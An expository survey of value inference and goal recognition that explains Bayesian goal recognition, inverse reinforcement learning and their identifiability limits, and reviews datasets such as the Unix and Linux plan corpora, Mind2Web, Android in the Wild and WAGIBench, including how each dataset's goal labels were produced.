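# Human behavior datasets with known goals for testing value inference

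## What value inference is and why testing it needs known goals

Value inference is the attempt to estimate a person's goals, preferences or values from behavior, including what the person says. Economists infer what workers care about from their job choices, and engineers use recordings of expert drivers to derive a standard by which a machine can drive. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) adds the examples of marketing analysts who study coupon redemptions and health researchers who study physicians' treatment decisions. In all these cases, the record contains situations and actions but not the person's own standard of success, which is what the researcher wants to learn.

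Value inference methods are hard to check. If a method infers from a shopper's clicks that she wants the cheapest option, it may be right, but those clicks cannot confirm the answer because the method has already used them. A test needs a record of behavior and a goal that researchers know from some other source.

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into identifying which values matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining those rankings into one for a society. Known goals are mostly relevant to the estimation step. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes value inference from "value learning", the problem of learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value. Liscio and colleagues argue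 that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match how people act in real life, but they also find that actions alone reveal values poorly. They therefore count both actions and the justifications people give for them as behavior.

### Goal, intention, preference, value, reward

Suppose a woman in Chicago learns on Tuesday that her father in Lisbon is seriously ill. She opens a travel site and finds a direct flight for $900 that lands on Thursday and a connecting one for $600 that lands on Friday. She buys the direct flight.

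Her *goal* is the outcome she is trying to bring about with these actions, which is to be with her father by Thursday. Her *intention* is her commitment to pursue that goal, along with a plan for doing so, such as leaving on Wednesday evening and taking a taxi to the hospital. Commitment separates intending from wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that an intention is "not merely predominant desire". The woman may have wanted to visit for months without intending to. The entry also describes intentions that exist before the person has taken any step toward carrying them out, such as a reviewer's intention to write about a book they have not yet opened. A method that works from actions alone could not find such an intention.

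A *preference* is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Here the woman prefers the early, expensive flight to the late, cheap one, and she could hold that preference without traveling.

A *value* is a lasting standard or priority that guides many separate goals. In her case, the value may be care for her family. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) quotes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as desirable aims that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles in people's lives". The same value could explain a weekly phone call or a loan to a brother, and she could have taken the same flight because of a different value, such as her good name among relatives.

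A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, so that a higher total means a better course of events. It is part of the researcher's mathematics and may not correspond to anything the woman computes. A simple one for this case subtracts 1 point for every $100 spent and adds 5 points for arriving a day earlier. The direct flight costs $300 more and arrives a day sooner, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2 points higher.

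The travel site's log records only a search, two results and a purchase. A guest at a Thursday wedding would have left the same entries.

### From actions to goals

Goal recognition means picking out which of several candidate goals an observed person is pursuing. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) defines a problem as the possible situations, the possible actions, a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. The recognizer works out how a person with each goal would probably act, then chooses the goal that makes the observed actions most likely. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the reverse of planning, since the recognizer starts from actions and looks for the goal. Early in a sequence, many candidates usually remain possible. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026)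 states explicitly that exactly one candidate is correct and that the recognizer does not see which. Scoring the recognizer's answer therefore requires someone else to know the correct goal.

Bayes' rule tells the recognizer how far an action should shift its opinion:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the action, and P(action) is the total probability of the action across all the candidates. Take two goals that a travel site considers equally likely, visiting a sick relative and going on holiday. The customer buys a ticket with an open return date. Suppose that people visiting a sick relative do so with probability 0.8 and holidaymakers with probability 0.4. The probability of the sick relative is then

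(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3.

An action that is twice as likely under one goal as under the other changes even odds to two to one in favor of that goal. A second, unrelated action with the same two probabilities would raise the probability of that goal to 80%. The result depends on the starting probability as well as the evidence. If only one customer in ten travels to a sick relative, the open return raises the probability from 10% to about 18%, and "holiday" remains the better guess. The result also depends on which goals are listed. If the customer is going to a wedding and weddings are not on the list, the probabilities of the two listed goals will still add up to one.

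In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) applied this rule to animated figures moving through simple mazes and compared its results with the judgments of human viewers. They call the inverse problem "ill-posed", meaning that the observations fit many explanations, so solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what people tend to want. Their comparison tested whether the model reasons as human observers do, but animated figures cannot show whether those observers are right about other people.

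Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function under which the observed behavior makes sense, so it doesn't need the list. A typical method starts with a guess at the reward and calculates how a person with that reward would behave. It then compares the result with the recorded trajectories (sequences of situations and the actions people took in them), adjusts the guess, and repeats until the two agree. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had developed closely related mathematics under another name. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

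Imitation learning is a simpler alternative that copies what people do in each situation without explaining why they do it. Researchers infer a reward instead because it should still apply when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust cite a Danish study that estimated car buyers' preferences under a high tax on new cars, then used them to predict what people would do under tax rates that Denmark had hardly ever tried. A mistaken reward can pass every check on the old data and still give wrong predictions under new conditions like these.

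### Noisy choice

People do not always choose the best option, so both kinds of method must allow for error. They usually do this by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × reward), where exp is the exponential function and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls β the "rationality constant". At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. For a sequence of choices, researchers replace the immediate reward with the total reward the person can expect from that action onward.

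With two options the formula reduces to

P(better option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in reward. The direct flight led by 2 points. With β = 1, the woman would book it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Now halve all the points, so that $100 costs half a point and a day gained is worth two and a half. The gap shrinks to 1. With β = 2 the product of β and the gap is 2 again, and the predicted rate is the same 88%. A woman who cares a good deal and chooses rather carelessly behaves exactly like one who cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, states the general point: a change in the scale of the reward can leave behavior untouched if the scale of the noise changes to match.

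For many purposes this does little harm, because both versions of the woman would pay up to $500 to arrive a day earlier and both rank the flights the same way. It becomes a problem when a researcher wants to know how strongly she cares, or whether she cares more than her brother does.

The noise can be interpreted in two ways. In the machine-learning version, it is randomness in the person's choices. Economists instead assume that the person chooses perfectly well, but for reasons the researcher cannot observe, such as meeting a friend during the stopover in Madrid. Kang proves that the two versions generate identical distributions of behavior when their scales are set equal. The 12% of cases in which the person chooses the connecting flight may therefore be lapses or good decisions, and collecting more booking records will not show which.

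### Why behavior alone does not fix the reward

Even if a researcher assumes noisy choice with a known β, the behavior does not determine the reward. Rawat and Rust show that any record can be reproduced perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. This reward credits the click on "buy" with the worth of everything the click leads to, so the woman appears to like buying tickets for that flight. The existing records cannot distinguish this reward from her actual goal, which is to be in Lisbon by Thursday. But if the airline reschedules the direct flight to land on Saturday, she will stop buying it, while the constructed reward predicts that she will continue.

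A researcher can address this ambiguity by assuming that the reward has a simple known form, or by fixing the reward of one reference action in each situation. Rawat and Rust warn that fixing it at the wrong value produces wrong rewards that still fit the data perfectly. Experiments help more, and they cite a proof that watching the same person in two environments that work differently enough can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the researcher knows how the person turns wants into actions.

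Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into actions, including any biases and errors. The observer must infer both from behavior alone. As a best case, they assume the observer knows the person's behavior completely and can predict every action.

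Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed behavior. The woman's booking fits a competent planner combined with a wish to see her father. It also fits a planner that always chooses the worst available option, combined with a wish to stay away from him, or a planner that books this flight whatever the reward, combined with no wishes at all. A helper who acted on the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible conduct under some reward function that fits the behavior.

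Most of the paper argues that the perverse explanations are not especially complicated, so a preference for simple theories would not remove them. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes two changes of sign, which add almost nothing to the program. The planner that ignores all rewards is simpler still, since describing it takes little more than describing the behavior. A sensible account of a real person has to include her biases in numerical detail. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify by how much, for which goods and for whom. The claim that sensible accounts are more complex is a conjecture, and the proofs hold only for "reasonable"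 programming languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The result about opposites is more damaging and does not depend on the conjecture.

The observer lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. Observing behavior cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently share many of them, since they judge what others want all the time and often agree. An observer who predicts every action correctly may still infer the opposite of the person's real goal, so accurate prediction does not show that a method has found the goal.

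How much this matters in practice depends on how good the assumptions are. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, with continuous actions, the assumed model of the person can be almost exactly right while the inferred reward is far off. But the bias that produces this result is constructed to affect precisely the actions that happen to be in the dataset. If the probabilities of actions vary smoothly enough with the reward (the technical condition is strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

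Chan and colleagues simulated people with known rewards and known biases, such as shortsightedness or undue optimism, and tried to recover the rewards from the simulated behavior. A method that modeled the bias correctly often did better than it could have with a perfectly rational person, because a shortsighted driver's maneuvers depend on how much the driver cares about speed, while rational drivers might merge and stay in lane however much they care about it. A method that treated systematic bias as random noise could do worse than one that ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess.

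Chan and colleagues explain that they simulated people because they would have had no access to real participants' true reward, and the participants' reports might have been subject to the same distortions as their actions. Elhadad and colleagues also used artificial trajectories. They give the example of a man who always walks to the grocery store through the park to the north. If he sets off east, he is probably going to work, but a goal recognizer that expects shortest paths would rate the two destinations as equally likely. In their test on a small grid, they made the walker inefficient by inserting needless turns. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, a recognizer that had learned from earlier walks scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall), against 0.57 for one built on optimal behavior. Because the researchers wrote the walks,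 the goals are known for certain, but the test covers only the kind of irrationality they thought of.

### Four sources of a goal label

To test whether a method works on people, researchers need real behavior and a goal label, the dataset entry that records what the person was trying to do. Labels come from four sources.

| Source | How it arises | What it establishes | Most obvious weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
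| Assigned goal | A researcher instructs the participant: "Find the cheapest flight to Lisbon" | Which task the participant received | The participant may misread it or not care about it |
| Payoff-set goal | A researcher pays, in money or points, for certain outcomes | Which outcomes the participant had an incentive to seek | The participant may also want other things, such as fairness or an early finish |
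| Stated goal | The person reports it before, during or after acting | What the person was able and willing to say | Memory, self-knowledge and candor all have limits |
| Attributed goal | An observer or a model ascribes it to the person | How the behavior looks from outside | The observer often has only the behavior under test to go on |

A goal label is *verified* when evidence independent of the behavior being interpreted supports it. An instruction sheet or a payment rule qualifies because it exists before the participant does anything. A message in which the woman told her brother on Tuesday night that she was flying out to see their father would also qualify, provided the method under test never receives it. This condition is easy to break because value inference counts what people say as behavior. If a method takes a person's explanation as input, its agreement with that explanation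 is not evidence that the method works.

An annotator who watches a recording of the woman's screen and writes "visiting family" provides weaker evidence of her goal, because the annotator inferred it from the same clicks and faced the same ambiguity as the method. Agreement between the two shows that the method can reproduce a human reading of the behavior, which is useful to know, but both may be making the same error. This is most likely where the assumptions people make about one another are wrong. An attributed goal becomes verified only if the observer had something else to rely on, such as knowledge of the father's illness.

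A label from outside the behavior rules out most of the rival explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it fixes all or part of the reward and leaves only the planner open. Even a verified goal is not certain, since researchers must still assume that the participant adopted the instructed goal, wanted the money, or told the truth. But each of these assumptions is narrower than "people are approximately rational", and researchers can often check it. In a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust cite, the goal was beyond reasonable doubt, because a server obviously wants to win the game. The researchers could therefore set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and use the serves to estimate the players' beliefs about where a serve is most effective.

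### Goals within goals

A person usually has several goals at once. An office worker searching through folders wants to find a file so that she can finish a report, and she wants to finish the report so that she can keep her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such series of goals, which end in something the person does for its own sake. "Find the file", "finish the report" and "keep the job" all correctly describe what the worker is trying to do. If a dataset doesn't specify which level of goal its labels describe, a method that answers "finish the report" can be marked wrong because the label is "find the file", even though both are correct.

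Behavior also reveals more about some levels than others. Opening folders and typing a file name is good evidence that she is looking for a file, but very weak evidence about her job, because a worker who had resigned and wanted to leave things in order would search the same way. An instruction usually fixes only the lowest level. A participant told to find a file may be doing it to earn a fee, help science or pass the time. Success at naming assigned tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method can find people's purposes in tasks they choose themselves.

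People also change goals partway through what they are doing. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have mailed a letter and hurried off to her next errand. With a single label for the whole walk, a method cannot get both halves right if she changed her mind, and a method that correctly identifies the mailbox as a goal gets no credit for it.

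Researchers also can't avoid the problem by assuming that the result was the goal. In the encyclopedia's entry on intention, a household pays a man to pump water into its cistern, and he keeps pumping after he realizes that the water is poisoned. He knowingly poisons the inhabitants, but their deaths are neither his goal nor a means to it. A dataset that recorded their deaths as his goal would mark the correct answer, "to earn his pay", as an error.

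## Computer task logs in which people were given a goal

The most direct way to obtain a verified goal is to write one down, give it to a participant, record what they do and check whether they reached it. Computer tasks suit this procedure because software can log every command or click, and the result, such as a changed setting, is often visible on the screen.

### Typed commands

In 1995, Lesh and Etzioni gave students in their department at the University of Washington short goals written in English. The students tried to reach each goal by typing commands into Unix, an operating system, and then reported whether they had succeeded. They could not use a few powerful shortcuts, such as pipes, which chain commands together. Blaylock and Allen, in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition* (2004), count 59 successful sessions and 11 different goals in the resulting Unix corpus.

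Lesh and Etzioni use a session of three commands to show how a recognizer should infer a user's goal. The user first types `cd /papers`, which moves her into a folder called "papers". She may be looking for a file, or she may want to know how much disk space the folder takes up. She is not looking for a free printer, because changing folders doesn't help with that. Next she types `ls`, and the computer lists two files, paper.tex and paper.ps. She may still want to know the disk space, since she could look up the two file sizes and add them. A quicker command exists, but people don't always use the quickest one. Then she types `grep motivating paper.tex`, which searches the file for the word "motivating". This doesn't help her measure disk space or find a file by its name, so she is probably looking for a file that contains the word.

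One of the assigned goals was almost the same: to find a file that contains "motivating" and has a name ending in ".tex". The recognizer began with 249 candidate goals, and 37 of them still fitted the students' commands at the end of their sessions. All 37 involved searching for a file that contains some word. Another goal was to find a file named "core". Students moved between folders and listed their contents until they saw it, and more than half of the 249 candidates still fitted everything they had typed. In both cases, the assigned goal can be identified from the instruction but not from the commands alone. The recognizer also assumes that every command serves the goal, which Lesh and Etzioni admit is false for habits such as returning to one's home folder.

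The University of Rochester used the same procedure in 2003 to collect its *Linux Plan Corpus* from students, faculty and staff in its computer science department. The corpus holds 547 sessions, and the 457 successful ones average 6.1 commands. Its 19 goal types are templates with blanks, such as "move all files named ___ to the folder ___".

Blaylock and Allen used the 457 successful sessions to test a recognizer that extends Bayes' rule to a whole session. For each goal type it calculates

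score(goal) = P(goal) × P(command 1 | goal) × P(command 2 | command 1, goal) × …

and it makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold. When the recognizer could name one goal type, 35.1% of its predictions were correct. When it could name two, the correct one was among them 66.7% of the time. Many of the errors confused near-twins, such as finding a file by its name and finding it by its extension. Others named a step toward the goal, since a person who wants to move a file must find it first. Moving and copying can also look identical until the last command.

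Some errors came from the participants. They typed `ln` when they meant `ls`, and one used `fgrep`, which searches for text inside files, to look for a file in a set of folders. Blaylock and Allen report that mistakes like these often ruined an entire session for the recognizer. Computer users make such mistakes, so a method for inferring their goals has to cope with them.

The University of Rochester's *Monroe Plan Corpus* contains no human behavior. A planning program randomly chose a goal and a starting situation in an imaginary disaster-response setting, then generated a valid sequence of actions. It did this 5,000 times, with 10 goal types and an average of 9.6 actions per sequence. The labels are certain because the program started from the goal. *Statistical Goal Recognition*, by the same university group, explains that the group turned to generated data because labeled human records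 are so hard to obtain. It also calls the assumption of a complete plan carried out without problems "untrue in all but the simplest of worlds". The corpus can show whether a recognizer handles many goals quickly and consistently, but not whether it can recognize people's goals.

### Agent training data in reverse

Much larger collections exist because developers want AI agents that can operate phones and websites. These agents must turn an instruction into the right taps and clicks, so their training data pair instructions with recordings of people carrying them out. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* that swapping input and output turns these data into a test of goal inference. The model receives the recording and must write the instruction without a list of candidates to choose from, which makes the test harder than the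 Unix test and closer to real use.

The researchers found many existing datasets unsuitable. Some contained only step-by-step directions such as "click this button", and others had instructions but no recordings. They chose one collection of web tasks and one of phone tasks.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a website and a few sample ideas from ChatGPT, proposed a realistic task of their own, and then demonstrated it. Each worker therefore wrote the goal label before acting, rather than following an instruction written by someone else.

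The workers could also revise the description after finishing the task. Deng and colleagues then checked every recording, discarded 61 of the original 2,411, and reworded 390 of the remaining descriptions to fit the recorded actions better. This makes the data cleaner for training an agent but less suitable for testing value inference, because about one label in six was changed to fit the behavior that the method must interpret. If a worker meant to book the cheapest room but booked the second cheapest by mistake, the revised label might omit the price. Mind2Web's original descriptions are therefore preferable for this purpose where they can be recovered.

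The phone recordings come from *Android in the Wild* (Rawles and Li, 2023), a far larger collection of 715,000 recorded episodes based on 30,000 different instructions. According to Berkovitch and colleagues, crowd workers, the researchers themselves, language models and technical documentation supplied the instructions, and annotators then carried them out on simulated phones. Android in the Zoo is a smaller selection from this collection, with fewer repeated tasks and fewer errors. Berkovitch and colleagues still rejected 17% of the phone recordings in a sample they checked, mostly because the actions did not accomplish what the label described. They rejected about 5% of the web recordings, some for technical faults such as badly rendered pages.

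### When two descriptions name the same goal

Free-text answers need a rule for deciding what counts as correct. Berkovitch and colleagues say that task A *satisfies* task B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfills A would also fulfill B. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", but the reverse is not true, because someone could fulfill the second task by buying a later ticket. Two descriptions *match* when each satisfies the other, and *partially match* when only one satisfies the other.

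Whether two goal descriptions match depends on the website or app. "Find a large dining table" matches "Find a dining table for 10–12 people" if the shop's filter defines large tables that way. The descriptions must also match on other days, not just the day of the task. If the cheapest flight to London costs $450, buying it also means buying a flight for under $500, but the two descriptions don't match because the cheapest flight might cost $520 tomorrow.

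The rule compares only what would happen on the screen, so two descriptions of the Lisbon booking would match even if the reason for the trip was a sick father in one and a wedding in the other. A perfect score would therefore show only that a method can identify the task.

### What people can recover

To measure how well humans infer goals, two language-processing specialists who didn't know the datasets wrote goals for 50 recordings from each dataset. On average, their descriptions matched the label 80% of the time on Mind2Web and 76% on Android in the Zoo. Most of the rest were partial matches.

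The two specialists also matched each other in 81% of cases on Mind2Web and 94% on Android in the Zoo. On the phone recordings, they agreed with each other much more often than with the instruction. Berkovitch and colleagues attribute most of this gap to goals that the recorded actions didn't reveal. For example, one participant was told to "Turn WiFi on" when it was already on, so they opened the settings page, saw that there was nothing to do, and stopped. The observers reasonably wrote something like "Show WiFi settings".

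In a similar case on the web, a participant asked to book a truck with 12-inch wheels chose the only such truck listed, which was also the cheapest. Both observers wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck. If the dataset had used observers' labels, this wrong answer would have become the ground truth, with perfect agreement. The assigned goal reveals the error, so assigning goals is worth the effort even when a method cannot be expected to infer them.

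*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating human agreement as "a practical upper bound" on what a model can achieve. The 80% and 76% figures measure agreement with the label, though the paper describes them as agreement between people. With only 50 recordings per dataset, either figure could be off by around ten percentage points.

The highest possible accuracy in inferring goals depends on how many goals produce the same recording. Suppose 100 recordings show someone opening the WiFi page and leaving, and 60 of these people were told to turn the WiFi on while 40 were told to check it. No method can name more than 60 of the goals correctly, and reaching 60 requires knowing which instruction is more common. A model can learn this from other labels in the same dataset, but a person new to the dataset can't. The model could therefore beat the human score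 without being better at inferring any individual's goal from their behavior.

### Model scores from 2024 to 2026

Berkovitch and colleagues tested two leading models of 2024. People judged 100 descriptions per dataset, and GPT-4o, another model, judged the descriptions for the full test sets of 1,013 web and 506 phone recordings. The table gives the share of full matches.

| Who wrote the goal | Mind2Web, human judge | Android in the Zoo, human judge | Mind2Web, GPT-4o judge | Android in the Zoo, GPT-4o judge |
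|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% | 54% | 36% |

These scores are out of date, but the models' mistakes are still instructive. GPT-4 often described the steps instead of the goal, and 12% of its answers began with "Navigate". Both models sometimes included details that the person could not have known in advance. For instance, someone who wanted recent news about Apple stock clicked on an article, and the model named that article as the goal.

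The automatic judge is a weak point. Its agreement with human judges was 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human judges agreed with each other at 0.77 to 0.91. In the phone results, GPT-4 scored 59% with human judges and 34% with the automatic one. Part of the drop comes from faulty recordings, which Berkovitch and colleagues removed only from the sample that people judged. But even if 17% of the full test set were faulty and GPT-4 failed on all of those recordings, its score would fall only to about 49%. The rest of the gap must come from the judge or from chance differences between the samples.

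Cohen and colleagues improved on these methods by splitting the task into two steps. First, a small model summarizes each screen and action, putting any guesses about the person's purpose in a separate field that the system discards. A second model, trained on labeled examples, then combines the summaries into one goal. To score the result, they split each description into separate facts, such as "book a flight", "to Los Angeles" and "on Friday", and counted how many facts the prediction and the label shared. On Mind2Web, the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 0.752 out of 1 with this method, compared with 0.659 when it processed the whole recording at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730. These scores give partial credit, so they can't be compared with the match rates in the table.

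Cohen and colleagues also used AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 phone demonstrations whose creators did not check the labels against the recordings. In one task, the person was told to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there were none. Experts wrote new goals for 100 recordings after viewing what the person did. When these goals replaced the original labels in scoring, the small model's score rose from 0.596 to 0.701 and the large model's from 0.635 to 0.724.

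Cohen and colleagues interpret the difference as noise in the original labels, and some of it surely is. But if a person was told to delete certain emails and the search for them came up empty, an expert who sees that search will not write "delete them" as the goal. The new labels are goals that observers attributed to the person, so the higher scores show that the models agree with careful observers. In such a case, the original label is the right answer for testing whether a method finds what the person was trying to do, even though it lowers all the scores.

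*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer recordings: 38 human sessions from the HumanWork collection, averaging 68 minutes and covering 15 assigned tasks in fields such as data analysis, writing and design. The system groups the actions into tasks without seeing the assignment. One AI judge found that the result captured the assigned task in 36 of the 38 sessions (94.74%), and a second judge found that it did in 34 (89.47%).

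An hour of work provides more evidence than seven clicks, and often leaves a document or chart that shows what the work was for. The judges also asked only whether the system had captured the task, which is easier than getting every detail right. People corrected errors in 89% of the sessions, searched around in 87% and switched between tasks in 61%. The result suggests that 2026 systems can usually identify which job someone is doing despite such detours, but with only 15 tasks it is weak evidence about computer work in general.

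### Newer recordings and the instructions behind them

Several larger or more varied collections have appeared since Mind2Web, and a tester needs to know whether participants were given the goal text in them. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest desktop collection, AgentNet, which has 22,625 tasks that people performed on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps. These participants were not given the goal text. They chose what to demonstrate from a list of about 200 applications and websites, reviewed the recording, and submitted it with a description of the goal. A language model then rewrote vague descriptions to fit the recording more closely, so the rewritten goals are partly attributed rather than purely stated by the participant. One advantage of AgentNet is that it keeps people's mistakes, which earlier collections often removed.

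In *VeriWeb* (2025), by contrast, a language model helped write the instructions, but human annotators were given the final version and carried it out, so the label is an assigned goal in the strict sense. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains over 10,000 demonstrations in 87 open-source desktop applications. Experts designed the tasks around what they would do in a real job. The demonstrations are recorded as continuous video, which preserves hesitations and cursor movements that occasional screenshots miss.

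*MemU-Bench* (2026) gave its operators only a sketch of what to accomplish and let them choose their own applications and steps. The 29 recordings are long, with up to 179 switches between applications. The benchmark's 118 tasks are for AI agents that have to learn from these recordings, so a goal-inference test would need to use the operators' sketches as labels.

In the A11y-CUA dataset, eight sighted and eight blind people were given the same 60 tasks. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, analyzed half of these tasks and found that the blind participants used only the keyboard while the sighted ones used both mouse and keyboard, but both groups tended to follow the same broader procedures. Researchers can use such data to test whether a method recognizes the goal or has only learned how sighted people usually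 click. AI agents that attempted the same tasks showed less correcting, recovering and help-seeking than people did, so recordings of agents are a poor substitute for recordings of people.

Two other recent collections get their labels from participants' own accounts. *GUIDE* (2026) uses what people said aloud as they worked. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses short statements that 90 phone users entered when they switched apps, supplemented with generated data.

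| Collection | Size | Participants | Source of the goal text | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix corpus | 59 successful sessions, 11 goals | Computer science students | Researchers | By email from Lesh, as of 1995 |
| Linux Plan Corpus | 547 sessions, 19 goal types | Students, faculty and staff of one department | Researchers | Free download from the University of Rochester, which asks users to cite it and get in touch |
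| Monroe Plan Corpus | 5,000 sessions, 10 goal types | None | Planning program | Same as the Linux corpus |
| Mind2Web | 2,350 tasks | Mechanical Turk workers | The worker, with later edits | Project page; CC BY 4.0 licence |
| Android in the Wild | 715,000 episodes | Human annotators | Crowd workers, researchers, language models, manuals | Google Research's GitHub repository |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 demonstrations | Human annotators | Task description | Public; Apache 2.0 licence |
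| AgentNet | 22,625 tasks | Crowd workers and staff of annotation companies | The participant, then a language model | Open release on the OpenCUA project page |
| HumanWork | 38 sessions, 15 tasks | Several people per task | Researchers | Public, for research use |

Where the table names no licence, users should check the terms in the repository before they redistribute recordings.

### Whose goal it is

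An assigned goal belongs to the researcher in the sense that it doesn't reflect the participant's deeper purposes. The students in Washington had no need for a file named "core", and a Mind2Web worker who proposed booking a truck was not moving house.

But following an instruction still means pursuing its outcome for a few minutes, and a completion check can provide evidence that someone did. Suppose that 90% of participants really try to do the task, that 80% of those who try succeed, and that 5% of the others reach the result by accident. Among the completed sessions, the share of people who tried is

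(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.72 ÷ 0.725,

or about 99%. If the WiFi is already on, however, everyone "completes" the task whether they try or not, and the share stays at 90%. A completion check is therefore informative only when the result would be unlikely without effort. Finding one particular file among hundreds meets this condition.

How success was checked also matters. The Unix students reported their own success, and they could have been wrong about having found the right file. Deng and colleagues inspected the recordings. *MemU-Bench* saves the device's final state, so a tester can confirm that a message was sent. Failure does not show that the participant lacked the goal in any of these cases. The Linux corpus has 90 sessions without success, and most of those people were presumably trying as hard as the others, so a test that excludes those sessions loses valid labels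 as well as bad ones.

A completed task also doesn't show that the assigned goal was the person's only goal. In the A11y-CUA sessions, blind participants more often added goals of seeking help, while sighted participants more often added goals of checking their work or arranging windows. A method that correctly detects these extra goals gets no credit for them when it is scored against the assigned task.

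We also can't tell from completion how much the participant cared about the details. A worker paid a fixed fee per task has reason to take the first acceptable hotel, so preferences inferred from her clicks may wrongly suggest that she doesn't care which hotel she books. Collection rules can instead encourage extra work. AgentNet asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five, which gave participants a reason to choose long procedures. IRL applied to their recordings could attribute the effect of these rules to a preference for complicated work.

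## Annotated demonstrations, and who wrote the goal label

People pursue most of their goals away from a keyboard. Cameras, microphones and eye trackers can record this behavior, but the recordings don't come with an instruction unless researchers supplied one. Depending on the dataset, the goal label came from a scriptwriter, the person recorded, a paid viewer, a language model, or a program that grouped the places where people's paths ended.

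### Goals fixed before the recording

Meta wants the assistant in its smart glasses to work out what the wearer would like it to do. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench, a benchmark that tests models on this task. It contains 3,477 first-person clips of 348 participants acting out 165 scripts while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin and then has a different kind of item in front of them. The reference goal is to look up whether that item can be recycled.

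The participant chooses the item, so the script leaves a blank in the label. After the recording, three raters watched the clip and filled in the blank, for instance with "styrofoam". The scriptwriters fixed the kind of goal in advance, but observers supplied its details. Each clip also comes with sound, the contents of seven phone apps, and descriptions of up to five earlier clips by the same person. The app contents are fictional, generated with a language model to protect participants' privacy.

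Veerabadran and colleagues score models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the reference goal from four options. On a subset of 584 questions, people chose correctly 93% of the time when the wrong options resembled the right one and 97% when they didn't. The best model reached 84% and 91%. In the open version, the model writes a goal, and a second model, given the reference goal and the script's cues, scores it 1 for "very relevant", 0.5 for "borderline relevant" or 0 for "irrelevant". GPT-4.1, the best model tested in 2025, averaged 0.55. The paper describes this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but the same average could come from 10% very relevant answers and 90% borderline ones.

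The judge agreed with human raters about which of two answers was better in 76.8% of cases, while human raters agreed with one another in 75.2%. These raters had watched the clip but did not know the reference goal, so their agreement with the judge shows that its decisions reflect what an onlooker would find plausible. The judge can also give full marks to a goal that differs from the reference. This suits an assistant, which may have several useful things to offer, but a test of value inference needs a stricter rule, such as the two-way match that Berkovitch and colleagues used for computer tasks.

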